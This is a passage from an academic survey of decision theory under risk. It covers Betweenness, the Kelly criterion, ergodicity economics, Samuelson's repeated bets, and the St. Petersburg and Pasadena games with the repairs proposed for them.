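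McGranaghan and colleagues found in 2026 that their subjects tended to violate betweenness by ranking a mixture above both of its parts.

### A better theory of rational caution?

None of this settles whether a rational agent should satisfy Betweenness. Buchak's theory allows agents to violate it, and the violations can be large. Rhoda, whose risk function is r(p) = p², is indifferent between a sure 25 units of utility and an even chance of 0 or 100. If a coin toss decides which of the two she gets, she faces a 25% chance of 0, a 50% chance of 25 and a 25% chance of 100. Its REU is

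0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75 = 18.75.

She would give up as much as 6 units to avoid tossing a coin between two options that she considers equally good.

Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, regard Betweenness as a compelling constraint that philosophers have overlooked. They agree with Buchak that expected utility theory rules out some reasonable preferences, but they reject her replacement because it violates Betweenness. They instead defend weighted utility theory as a normative theory.

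Rhoda's pattern looks strange, but the obvious argument against it may assume too much. The argument is that she will hold something worth 25 whichever way the coin lands, so the toss must be worth 25. The sure-thing principle, which Buchak rejects, rests on this style of reasoning. Anyone who accepts the reasoning here but not in Allais's problem needs to explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the result of a coin toss between equally good options doesn't matter, whereas in Allais's problem it matters a great deal which ticket the agent draws.

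A mixture can also seem better than its parts. In Mark Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. But the coin makes the outcome fairer, so a defender of Betweenness can count fairness as part of the outcome. It is harder to see what the coin changes for Rhoda.

Betweenness also helps with free information, which caused the most serious trouble for REU. In Briggs's case, Rhoda prefers A to B but switches to B if she learns that her ticket is among the first eleven. B is a mixture of a sure $1 million and the gamble B would give her after she learns this, a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If an agent preferred that gamble to the sure million, Betweenness would require it to prefer B to A from the start. An agent that satisfies Betweenness and chooses A can therefore learn this about its ticket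 without coming to prefer B.

But the problem returns in Allais's other choice, where this agent prefers D to C. If it learns that its ticket is among the first eleven, C becomes a sure million and D becomes the same 10/11 chance of $5 million, so it switches to C. If it foresees this and can't commit to a plan, it will turn down the information, even if offered a small bonus to accept it. Betweenness makes this kind of conflict rarer, but an agent with Allais's preferences can't avoid it altogether.

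Williamson and Bottomley also object that expected utility theory and REU theory both require an agent to treat risk the same way for small stakes as for large ones. In expected utility theory, the agent is always risk-neutral about utility, and in REU theory, it applies one risk function to all stakes. The table shows how three of the agents above value an even chance of a prize or nothing. Utility is proportional to money for all three agents, and the weights in the last row fall steadily from 1.5 at $0 to 1 at $100.

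| Agent | Prize of $100 | Prize of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rhoda, r(p) = p² | $25 | 25¢ |
| Gul's agent, β = 0.5 | $40 | 40¢ |
| Weighted utility | $40 | 49.9¢ |

The agent with weighted utility is cautious about $100 but almost risk-neutral about $1, because $0 and $1 have nearly the same weight. That seems sensible as a standard for choice, but weighted utility with smooth weights is no better than ordinary concave utility at explaining why people refuse small bets.

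A more serious difficulty is that an agent's preferences don't fully determine its utilities in this theory. The agent in the last row has utility proportional to money and gives more weight to $0 than to $100. But we can describe the same preferences by giving $0 and $100 equal weights and changing the utility function so that $40 lies halfway between them in utility. On the first description, the agent is indifferent between $40 and the toss because it gives more weight to bad outcomes, and on the second, because of how much it values $40. In Buchak's theory, by contrast, preferences do determine the utilities. Defenders of weighted utility need some further way to find out what the outcomes are worth to the agent before they can say that the theory separates caution from the value of outcomes.

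## Does repeating a bet change how much risk to take?

The theories so far are about valuing one gamble at a time, but most people take thousands of risks in a lifetime, and good and bad luck partly cancel over a long series. Whether repetition settles how much risk a rational agent should take depends partly on how the bets combine. Each bet multiplies a gambler's wealth if they reinvest the winnings, but only adds to it or subtracts from it if the stakes are fixed sums.

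### The Kelly criterion

Suppose a gambler can repeatedly stake any fraction f of their wealth at even money, and wins 60% of the time. A win multiplies their wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In a long game about 60% of the rounds are wins, so the logarithm of wealth grows per round by about

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

This is highest when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. A gambler who always stakes 20% can expect growth of about 2% a round in the long run. The table shows what happens to $100 at other stakes:

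| Stake | Growth of expected wealth per round | Typical growth per round | Median wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | $450 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | $749 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | $78 |
| 60% | 12% | −8.1% | 2¢ |
| 100% | 20% | ruin | $0 |

Over-betting is costly because a gain and a loss of the same percentage don't cancel. Someone who wins 40% and then loses 40% has only 84% of what they started with. The typical gambler loses money on a favorable bet at any stake above about 39%. Staking everything gives the highest expected wealth, about $8 billion after 100 rounds, but the chance of having any money left by then is less than 1 in 10²².

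Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, derived the rule for a gambler who receives tips about baseball games over an unreliable private wire. The maximum growth rate of the gambler's wealth equals the rate at which the wire transmits information. Kelly proved that someone who stakes the growth-optimal fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. In 1961, Leo Breiman extended the comparison to strategies whose stakes vary. He also showed that, for very large wealth targets, no other strategy reaches the target meaningfully sooner on average.

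Kelly's rule is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth in each round, but Kelly denied that it depended on how much the gambler values money. The logarithm matters because it adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to it. If the gambler could bet only a dollar a week and could not reinvest his winnings, he should maximize his expected winnings.

The economist Paul Samuelson objected that the strategy with the highest long-run growth need not have the highest expected utility. For someone whose utility is the square root of wealth, the best stake in the 60% game is about 38%, at which typical growth is only 0.1% a round. After 1,000 rounds, a Kelly bettor, who stakes 20%, would be ahead of them with a probability of about 99.9%. Yet their expected utility from staking 38% is more than 100 times that from staking 20%, because rare long winning streaks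 add so much to it. A more cautious person with utility −1/w would stake about 10%. Both would choose the same fraction whether the game lasted one round or a thousand, so neither has a reason to move towards 20% in a longer game.

Kelly wrote that if the game stopped after a fixed number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler compared being broke with having a fortune. His theorem is therefore good advice for someone who wants long-run growth, but it doesn't prove that everyone should want it.

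### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters thinks the case for maximizing growth is much stronger. His standard example is a fair coin that adds 50% to a player's wealth on heads and takes away 40% on tails. Averaged over many players, wealth is multiplied by (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05 each round, a gain of 5%. But one head and one tail multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,000 and the median is 52 cents. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few of them hold nearly all the money.

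A quantity is ergodic if its average over time for one individual equals its average over many individuals at once. Wealth in this game is not ergodic. *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) argues that many puzzles in economics disappear once economists carefully distinguish these two averages. An expected value averages over all possibilities, but no player experiences all of them. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) puts the burden of proof on anyone who uses expected values, because averaging this way "assumes an infinite number of parallel universes".

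Ergodicity economics replaces expected utility with the growth rate of wealth over time. An agent should maximize the expected logarithm of wealth when bets multiply wealth, and expected wealth when bets add fixed sums. On this view, caution comes from how bets change wealth rather than from a personal taste for risk.

This explains well why logarithmic utility suits investors, but it departs less from expected utility theory than it seems to. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), which defends Peters's approach, shows that the growth rate can be written as the expected change in some function of wealth, so an agent that maximizes growth also maximizes an expected utility. The orthodox theory also does not recommend staking everything on the coin, since an agent with logarithmic utility would refuse. The axioms behind expected utility do not assume that anyone experiences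 the average of all outcomes.

Researchers still dispute whether the way wealth changes should determine an agent's attitude to risk. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) replied to Peters in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, published in the same journal as his work. In a post collected by Altmetric, one of the three wrote that the theory "is faithful to only a narrow subset of preferences". The objection seems right, because under the theory two people with equal wealth who are offered the same coin bet would have to choose alike, even if one is saving for old age and the other needs the money for an operation next week.

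Whether to take the bet also depends on the stake. *In this particular battle between physicists and economists, I'm taking the economists' side* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, argues that someone should take such a bet with $100 unless it is their last $100. A growth maximizer could agree, because the growth-optimal stake on Peters's coin is 25% of wealth. The coin is a bad deal only for people who have to stake too much.

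The best evidence for ergodicity economics as a description of behavior comes from an experiment by Meder and colleagues, *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021). People chose between gambles in two settings, one where gambles changed their wealth by fixed sums and one where gambles multiplied it. The researchers estimated a utility function for each setting. The estimates were close to linear with fixed sums and close to logarithmic with multiplication, as growth maximization predicts. An agent with one fixed utility function of wealth would not show this change.

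This result is a success for a theory that some economists dismiss as untestable. But people could show a similar shift without thinking about long-run growth, if they judge percentages by their ratios and sums by their differences. The result also doesn't show whether people ought to maximize growth.

### Refusing one bet and accepting a hundred

Samuelson (1963) had earlier made a related argument about fixed sums. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, he recalls offering some lunch companions an even chance to win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. The hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall.

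Samuelson proved that this is inconsistent with expected utility maximization if the colleague would refuse the single bet at every wealth level the series could take him to. Whatever happened in the first 99 bets, he would rather skip the last one, so 99 bets are better for him than 100. By the same reasoning, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none.

The colleague was impressed by how likely he was to come out ahead, but the possible loss also grows, up to $10,000. Choosing whichever option will probably do better can lead to cyclical preferences. Suppose X gives a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100, Y gives nothing, and Z gives a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $100. X will probably beat Y and Y will probably beat Z, but Z beats X about 74% of the time if the two are independent. The same worry applies to preferring Kelly's strategy merely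 because it almost always ends up ahead.

Samuelson suggested that the colleague wanted to divide the risk rather than add to it, and so should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2. Insurance works the same way. If a company insures more ships but has the same owners, their largest possible loss increases, whereas bringing in more owners leaves each with a smaller share of the risk.

CARA agents never face the colleague's conflict. Each independent bet multiplies the expected value of e^(−αw) by the same factor, and the agent accepts only if this factor is below 1. With α = 0.01 per dollar, the factor for Samuelson's bet is

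0.5e^(−2) + 0.5e^(1) ≈ 1.43,

so the agent refuses. For a hundred bets the factor is 1.43¹⁰⁰, and the agent refuses those too. In money, one bet is worth about −$35.54 to this agent and a hundred are worth −$3,554.

Other agents can consistently refuse one bet but accept a series, as the colleague did, if they would accept the single bet at some wealth levels. Suppose the colleague counts each dollar he falls below his present wealth as a loss of $2.50. One bet is worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25 to him, but two are worth 0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 500 = 25. Samuelson's theorem doesn't apply, because he would accept the single bet if he were already $200 richer.

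*Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) examines agents that become less cautious as their wealth grows. This trait is not enough by itself to justify refusing a single bet but accepting a series of them. For example, an agent with logarithmic utility refuses the single bet only if it owns less than $200, and then it can't risk losing $10,000 over the series.

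The colleague's own reason suggests another defense. Stefánsson (2018) notes in *Is risk aversion irrational?* that refusing the bet seems reasonable if losing $100 hurts more than winning $200 pleases. Someone who settles a hundred bets at once may feel only the total, which would spare him dozens of small disappointments. Samuelson's proof excludes such feelings because it assumes that only wealth matters.

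### Does the long run make caution pointless?

Unlike a CARA agent, Rhoda, who maximizes REU with the risk function r(p) = p², shares the colleague's preferences even if her utility is proportional to money. There is a simple way to calculate how she values a gamble. Since p² is the chance that two independent plays both do at least so well, she values it at the expected result of the worse of two plays. For Samuelson's bet, this gives:

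- One bet: −$25.
- Two bets: −$12.50.
- Three bets: about $9.
- A hundred bets: about $4,155, or $41.55 each.

The expected winnings grow in proportion to the number of bets, but the amount she deducts for risk grows only with the square root of that number. As the series gets longer, her value per bet approaches the risk-neutral $50.

Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, turns this apparent advantage of REU theory into an objection. Real choices are always part of a series. Someone who chooses each morning between a bicycle and an unreliable train will face the same choice hundreds of times. If Rhoda can stick to a plan, and should choose as she would after considering her whole life, she should take nearly every small favorable risk. REU theory then can't justify the everyday caution that made it attractive.

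Buchak could reply that Rhoda need not be resolute, but resolute choice was her best defense against Briggs's case about free information. Without it, Rhoda may do badly here too. If she knows which bet is the hundredth, she expects to refuse it, so she refuses the ninety-ninth, and so on back to the first. Yet she would pay more than $4,000 to bind herself to accept them all. In *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, Stefánsson (2020) compares this to a noncooperative game between a person's selves at different times.

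Another reply is to let Rhoda decide how far ahead to look. Thoma objects that the same risk function could then fit almost any behavior, so it would no longer describe a stable attitude to risk.

In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao extends the argument to expected utility maximizers who are cautious about moral value. In one of his cases, a health official can save 400 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 1,000 or nobody. Over 100 independent repetitions, always taking the risk has only about a 1.8% chance of saving fewer people than always choosing the certain option. Zhao uses a result from Ross's *Adding Risks* (1999) to argue that in a long enough series, every agent who isn't "extraordinarily risk-averse" would prefer always to choose the option with the higher expected value.

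This excludes agents whose utility falls exponentially as losses grow, including all CARA agents. Calling them extraordinary is fair when the stakes are large. For example, our agent with α = 0.01 would rather lose $5,000 for certain than take a 1 in 10²¹ chance of losing $10,000.

Few officials will face an epidemic a hundred times, so Zhao also considers the combined effect of everyone's choices. If each official chooses the safe option, together they produce a result that nearly all of them would have rejected as a general policy. Zhao concludes that each should follow the rule they would want everyone to follow. An official might object that their own choice doesn't affect anyone else's. Zhao replies that they would be making an unjustified exception for themselves, but this reply relies on a moral principle that a defender of caution need not accept.

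*Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (Wilkinson 2022) reaches a similar conclusion without that principle. Under evidential decision theory, an agent considers what its choice is evidence for, as well as what it causes. If the universe contains many agents who think almost exactly alike, one agent's decision to take a risk is evidence that the others will take similar risks. An altruist who cares about all the results is in effect choosing for a very large number of independent gambles, and so should be risk-neutral. *The evidentialist's wager* (MacAskill et al. 2021) also relies on such correlated decision-makers. The argument doesn't apply to someone who counts only what their choice causes, and applies only weakly to someone betting for their own benefit.

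In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson defends risk aversion against the argument from repetition. One problem with the argument is that the series of bets may have to be extremely long. For a choice between curing one person of blindness for certain and a 1% chance of curing 101, Wilkinson calculates that an agent with square-root utility needs about 2,540 repetitions before it prefers the risky option, and one with logarithmic utility about 5,060. Rhoda needs around 320,000, because the risky option is only slightly better on average and its results vary enormously.

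Even a long series of choices may not outweigh one very large risk. Wilkinson gives the example of Harry Truman's decision whether to use nuclear weapons, which no number of choices about lunch could offset. Zhao accepts this exception and also concedes that someone near the end of life may have too few choices left for the argument to apply. These exceptions are important because a theory of risk matters most when the stakes are high.

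Wilkinson also suggests that people who remain cautious over a long series may be more risk-averse than we assumed. This explanation is much less convincing for bets as good as Samuelson's. To refuse the package of a hundred bets, Rhoda would need a risk function of pᵏ with k above 1,000, which means she would value a 99.9% chance of a prize at less than 40% of the prize.

The long-run argument is therefore strong for modest risks that people face often. *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* (Rabin and Bazerman, 2019) similarly advises managers to think about their decisions as a portfolio. But the risks have to be largely independent. If a single coin toss settled all hundred of Samuelson's bets, Rhoda would face an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $10,000, which she values at −$2,500, a hundred times as bad as one bet.

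## What is a gamble worth when its expectation is infinite or undefined?

To rank gambles by expected value or expected utility, we need those expectations to exist, and for some simple gambles they don't. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ dollars if the first heads comes on toss n. That means $2 if it takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each prize is twice as large as the one before but half as likely, so they all add the same amount to the expected value:

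½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

This sum grows without limit, so an agent that maximizes expected dollars should pay any finite price to play. But the player has a 75% chance of winning $4 or less, and only about a 1 in 500 chance of winning more than $1,000.

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Harris Nover accept that the St. Petersburg game is worth more than any finite sum, in an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* quotes. If the game stops after at most ten tosses, it is worth $10, and if it stops after at most a hundred, it is worth $100. The full game is better than every shortened version, so it must be worth more than any finite amount. This is awkward because every prize is finite, so the player will always win less than the game was supposedly worth.

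### Early answers

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described a version of the game that used a die in a letter of 1713. Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin in 1728. The name comes from the St. Petersburg journal in which Nicolaus's cousin Daniel discussed the problem in 1738.

Nicolaus thought that we should treat very small probabilities as zero. The naturalist Buffon later set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 had about that chance of dying within the next day and didn't worry about it. Under this rule, only the first 13 tosses matter, and the game is worth $13. But the fact that people ignore a risk doesn't show that ignoring it is rational. The rule also depends on how finely we divide up the outcomes. Any particular order of a shuffled deck of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, so we would have to ignore every possible order. Philosophers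 still defend more careful versions of the rule.

Cramer answered that sensible people value money "in proportion to the usage that they may make of it". He first suggested that beyond some point, more money makes no difference. Suppose that point is 2²⁴ dollars, or nearly $17 million. The first 24 prizes still contribute $1 each. Every later prize counts as 2²⁴ dollars, and the chance of winning one of them is 1 in 2²⁴, so together they add $1. The game is therefore worth $25.

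Cramer also showed that utility doesn't have to stop rising. If it is the square root of the prize, the game is worth about $5.83. Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility instead. For a player with no other wealth, the expected utility is

½ ln 2 + ¼ ln 4 + ⅛ ln 8 + … = (½ + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) ln 2 = 2 ln 2 = ln 4,

so the game is worth exactly $4. A richer player should pay more, up to about $11 with a fortune of $1,000 and $21 with a fortune of $1 million.

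Other critics pointed out that no bank could pay the largest prizes, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey concluded that anyone who offers the game "is a liar". If a bank had 2⁴⁰ dollars, about $1.1 trillion, it could pay the full prize only when the coin took 40 tosses or fewer. If it paid out all its money in every longer game, the calculation would be the same as for Cramer's ceiling, and the game would be worth $41.

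This is a good reason not to pay much for an actual ticket, but it doesn't remove the theoretical problem. If the player assigns any positive probability to the bank being able to pay every prize, the expected value is infinite again. The prizes needn't be money, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests days in Heaven, which might not become less valuable as they add up.

### What people bid

Philosophers have usually guessed at what people would pay. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, think most of us would pay no more than $25. Benjamin Hayden and Michael Platt tested what people would pay in 2009 by asking them to bid real money for one play. The bids were typically less than twice the smallest prize, or under $4 in the version above.

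That is lower than most of the early answers predict. Someone with logarithmic utility and even modest savings should bid more than $4. Doubts about whether the bank could pay don't seem to be the main reason either, because hypothetical bids changed only a little when Hayden and Platt limited the number of tosses. They suggest that people bid as if they cared about the median prize rather than the average. This describes the bids fairly well, but the median would be a poor general rule for choice because it ignores how good or bad the less likely outcomes are.

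### Menger's larger prizes

In 1934, the mathematician Karl Menger showed that concave utility solves the problem only for the original prizes. Suppose the player has logarithmic utility, and the game now pays e^(2ⁿ) dollars if the first heads comes on toss n. The first five prizes are about $7, $55, $3,000, $9 million and $79 trillion. Their utilities are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the same as the original dollar prizes, so the expected utility is infinite.

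The same method works against any utility function without a ceiling. For each n, some prize has a utility of at least 2ⁿ, and a game that offers these prizes has infinite expected utility. If utility has a ceiling, the prizes Menger needs don't exist.

Weighting probabilities doesn't solve the problem in general either. Rhoda, who maximizes risk-weighted expected utility with r(p) = p², values the original game at only $3 if her utility is proportional to money. But if the prizes are 4ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ dollars, each possible further toss adds another $3 and the total is infinite. Buchak recognizes this problem, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia she also has to let agents ignore sufficiently small probabilities. Cumulative prospect theory does worse, because it gives small probabilities extra weight. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, even the original game has infinite value,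 since each further toss eventually adds about 21% more than the one before.

Modern discussions therefore use prizes measured in utility. From here on, we assume that each dollar is worth one unit of utility, however many dollars the agent has.

### The Pasadena game

An infinite expectation at least puts the St. Petersburg game above every sure sum. *Vexing expectations* (Nover and Hájek, 2004) introduced the Pasadena game, which has no expectation. It uses the same coin tosses, but if the first heads comes on toss n, the payoff is (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ × 2ⁿ/n dollars, so the player wins money if n is odd and loses it if n is even.

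| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −$2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $2.67 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −$4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | $6.40 | 1/5 |

If we add up the last column in this order, we get 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … = ln 2, or about 69 cents. But we could also take two losses after each gain:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − …

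Subtracting the first loss in each group from the gain before it leaves 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is half the original series. The rearranged series therefore adds up to ½ ln 2, or about 35 cents, although it has the same terms as the original.

We can get any other total, because the gains alone add up to infinity and so do the losses. To make the game worth $2, we add gains until the total passes $2, which takes eight of them. Subtracting the first loss brings the total down to about $1.52. We add more gains until the total passes $2 again, subtract the next loss, and so on. The terms keep shrinking, so the total converges to $2.

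Nover and Hájek argue that the game's value can't depend on adding the terms in the order of the tosses, even if that order seems natural. In their story, each possible payoff is on its own card, and someone drops the cards and picks them up in a different order, but the game is still the same. Under standard theory too, a game has an expectation only if every order gives the same total. Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014) explain in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value* that this requires the gains or the losses to have a finite sum.

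The Altadena game pays $1 more than the Pasadena game however the coin lands, so it is clearly better. But neither game has an expectation, so comparing expectations can't rank Altadena higher. This makes it harder to accept that the Pasadena game simply has no value. Terrence Fine proved that the standard axioms are compatible with any finite values for the two games, so an agent could satisfy the axioms and still prefer Pasadena. In *Complex Expectations*, Hájek and Nover take this as a reason to look for further axioms.

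### Comparing games toss by toss

Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory (2008) compares two games directly instead of valuing each one separately. The agent takes the difference between the two payoffs in each state, multiplies it by the state's probability, and adds up the results. Altadena pays $1 more than Pasadena in every state, so it is $1 better.

The theory also covers cases in which neither game is better in every state. Suppose a game pays $1 more than the St. Petersburg game, except that it pays $1 less if the first heads comes on toss 100. Both games have infinite expectations, but the new game's expectation relative to the St. Petersburg game is just under $1.

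However, this comparison works only if both games depend on the same tosses. If Altadena and Pasadena use separate coins, the expected gains and expected losses from choosing one over the other are both infinite, so there is no relative expectation. Yet using a second coin doesn't seem to make Altadena any less attractive. The theory also can't compare the Pasadena game with doing nothing, since the difference between their payoffs is just the Pasadena game's payoff, which has no expectation.

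*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a pair of lottery tickets that raise a similar problem. The prizes are powers of two, and one ticket is worth twice as much as the other, with either equally likely to be the more valuable. The chance that they are worth $1 and $2 is 1/4, and each larger pair is three quarters as likely as the one before.

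Suppose Bill owns ticket A and can swap it for ticket B. If A is worth $1, then B is worth $2. For any other value of A, B has a 3/7 chance of being worth twice as much and a 4/7 chance of being worth half as much, so its average value is 8/7 of A's. Whatever A is worth, B is worth more on average, so Bill pays a cent to swap. But the same reasoning then favors A over B, so he pays another cent to swap back.

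This is the Pasadena problem again, because the total depends on how we group the differences. Each group favors B if we group them by the value of A, and favors A if we group them by the value of B. Colyvan's theory therefore doesn't recommend either swap, but it doesn't imply that the tickets are equally good either. Arntzenius and colleagues would accept a ban on unbounded utility only as a last resort, because they think it would restrict decision theory arbitrarily.

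### Averaging over many plays

In *Strong and weak expectations*, Easwaran gives the Pasadena game a value of its own by considering what happens when someone plays it many times. If we fix a large enough number of plays in advance, the average payoff will almost certainly be close to 69 cents. Easwaran calls this number the game's weak expectation and suggests using it to value a single play. Altadena's weak expectation is $1.69, so by this measure it is worth $1 more than Pasadena, even if the games use different coins. When a gamble has an ordinary finite expectation, its weak expectation is the same number.

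The word "weak" refers to the weak law of large numbers. The strong law would require the average to settle down as play continues, but in the Pasadena game the average will, with probability one, eventually rise above and eventually fall below any given level. A player who can stop whenever they like can therefore be almost certain of eventually making any profit they want, whatever the fixed price per play. The house has the same advantage if it can decide when to stop. The long-run argument for a price of 69 cents works only if both sides fix the number of plays in advance.

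The number of plays also has to be enormous. A single payoff at least as large as the number of plays moves the average by at least $1, and the chance of such a payoff falls to 1% only when the series is more than 10²⁸ plays long. Nobody will ever play that many times, so it is unclear why the average should determine the price of one play. Alexander (2011) argues in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, using a modified version of the game, that the weak expectation can be a very poor guide to a single play.

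Sprenger and Heesen object that the argument requires us to ignore the small chance that the average ends up far from 69 cents. If we may ignore unlikely outcomes, we can get almost any value we like by choosing which ones. Suppose we ignore all losses after toss 100 and all gains after toss 200. These outcomes have a total probability of less than 1 in 10³⁰, but the rest of the game is worth $1.03. If we ignore only the largest losses, the game is worth an infinite amount.

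Easwaran's method avoids this by cutting off gains and losses at the same size, but Sprenger and Heesen reply that choosing this cutoff assumes what he needs to prove. They do find a use for weak expectations if utility is bounded. As the number of plays grows, everyone's price for the average payoff approaches 69 cents, whatever the shape of their utility function. For a single play, people's prices can still differ.

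Some gambles have no weak expectation. A gamble has a finite one only if the chance of gaining or losing more than x shrinks faster than 1/x as x grows. In the Pasadena game, the chance of a payoff larger than 2ⁿ/n, in either direction, is 1/2ⁿ. Multiplying the two gives 1/n, which goes to zero, so the condition holds. Paul Bartha's Arroyo game pays n + 1 dollars with probability 1/(n(n + 1)), as a gain if n is odd and a loss if n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability again gives 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. But the chance of gaining or losing more than n dollars is exactly 1/n, which doesn't shrink fast enough, so the game has no weak expectation.

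### Combining the repairs

Bartha (2016), in *Making Do Without Expectations*, discusses both Pasadena's missing expectation and its weak one. His own relative utility theory measures how far one gamble lies between two others. For finite utilities, the relative utility of x compared with y, starting from a base z, is

(u(x) − u(z)) / (u(y) − u(z)).

To value gambles with infinite expectations, we ask the agent to compare mixtures of them. For example, we might use three versions of the St. Petersburg game: the original, one that pays $1 more and one that pays $2 more. If the agent is indifferent between the version that pays $1 more and a coin toss between the other two, that version has a utility of ½ relative to the other two.

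The agent has to provide these preferences, so the theory offers little help to someone who doesn't know what to think of the games. Two gambles may also have the same relative utility even if one is strictly better. For example, $10 and $20 both have a relative utility of zero when compared with the St. Petersburg game, with $0 as the base, because any chance of playing the game is better than either sum. Colyvan and Hájek, in *Making Ado Without Expectations*, conclude that neither Colyvan's theory nor Bartha's solves all the problems.

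Vallentyne and Lauwers combine Colyvan's idea with Easwaran's. They take the difference between two gambles' payoffs in each state and then find the weak expectation of that difference. Suppose a game pays the St. Petersburg prize plus the Pasadena payoff, using the same tosses for both. This game differs from the plain St. Petersburg game by the Pasadena payoff, which has a weak expectation of 69 cents, so the combined game is 69 cents better.

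Vallentyne and Lauwers also allow a value to be a range. We can rearrange the signs of the Pasadena payoffs so that the running total keeps moving between 0 and 1 without settling. They judge this game to be worth at least $0 and at most $1. This seems reasonable, and it is more informative than saying the game has no defined value.

Vallentyne and Lauwers hold that two St. Petersburg tickets are incomparable rather than equally good if they offer the same chance of every prize but pay out in different states. They say the same about an example of Martin Peterson's, in which one game includes a free St. Petersburg ticket with a probability of 1/4 and a very similar game includes one with a probability of 1/8. Most people would think the first game obviously better.

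Wilkinson (2024), in *Flummoxing expectations*, argues that existing extensions of expected utility theory often fail to rank options even when the right ranking is obvious, and proposes a stronger one called Invariant Value Theory. It violates Independence, but Wilkinson defends it by proving that no theory can fully satisfy Independence without violating other conditions that together seem just as plausible. Fully repairing expected utility theory may therefore require giving up one of its own axioms.

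### Pizza or Chinese?

Before proposing relative expectations, Colyvan suggested that the Pasadena game has no expected utility and that we should accept this. Hájek and Nover replied, in *Perplexing expectations*, that the current axioms leave the value open but further axioms might determine it. A moderate version of Colyvan's view would still let us rank some of these games. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), for instance, an agent that relies on stochastic dominance may choose either the Pasadena game or a sure $100, since neither dominates the other. The Altadena game does dominate the Pasadena game, so the agent must prefer Altadena.

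The main objection to leaving the Pasadena game without a value is that ordinary options then lose their expected utilities too. Hájek and Michael Smithson imagine someone choosing between pizza and Chinese food who assigns a tiny probability to playing the game after either meal. The game's expected gains and losses are both infinite and remain so when multiplied by that probability, so neither meal has an expected utility and the person cannot choose between them by comparing expected utilities.

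If choosing either pizza or another meal brings any chance of playing the St. Petersburg game, both meals have infinite expected utility. They therefore come out equal, however bad the pizza is.

The repairs help here, even if they don't assign a value to every strange game. If the person would play the same game with the same tosses after either meal, the game cancels out of Colyvan's comparison and only the food matters. But if pizza makes the Pasadena game even slightly more likely, part of the game remains in the difference and there is no relative expectation. Vallentyne and Lauwers point out that weak expectations solve this too, because an extra chance p of playing adds only p × 69 cents. The problem returns if pizza changes the chance of playing the Arroyo game, which has no weak expectation.

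The diner might instead give all these games a probability of exactly zero. Wilkinson (2026) finds this fairly plausible in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*. We may know that nobody will ever play the Pasadena game, perhaps because it would break a law of physics. Ruling out a particular probability distribution over amounts of future value also need not be overconfident, even if ruling out any particular amount would be.

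Wilkinson thinks the value of the far future poses a more realistic problem. Suppose civilization spreads to many places, and the expansion of the universe eventually carries them too far apart to affect one another. A disaster in one place then leaves the others unharmed, so civilization becomes harder to destroy as it spreads. Suppose also that each settlement is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out, and that life in the settlements is equally likely to be good or bad on average.

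On this model, the probabilities of enormous totals of good or bad life fall so slowly as the totals grow that the expected gains and the expected losses are both infinite, as in the Pasadena game. The model's expectation is therefore undefined, even if good lives are more likely than bad ones. If someone gives the model any positive probability, their overall expectation for the future is undefined too.

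This is a problem for anyone who counts all lives equally, adds up their value and maximizes the expected total. They couldn't even conclude that two breakfast cereals are equally good when the choice doesn't affect the probabilities of different futures. The model is speculative, and growth of this kind may be physically impossible, but to avoid the problem on those grounds, a person would have to give this model and every other model with the same feature a probability of zero. That seems much harder to justify than ruling out a peculiar coin game.

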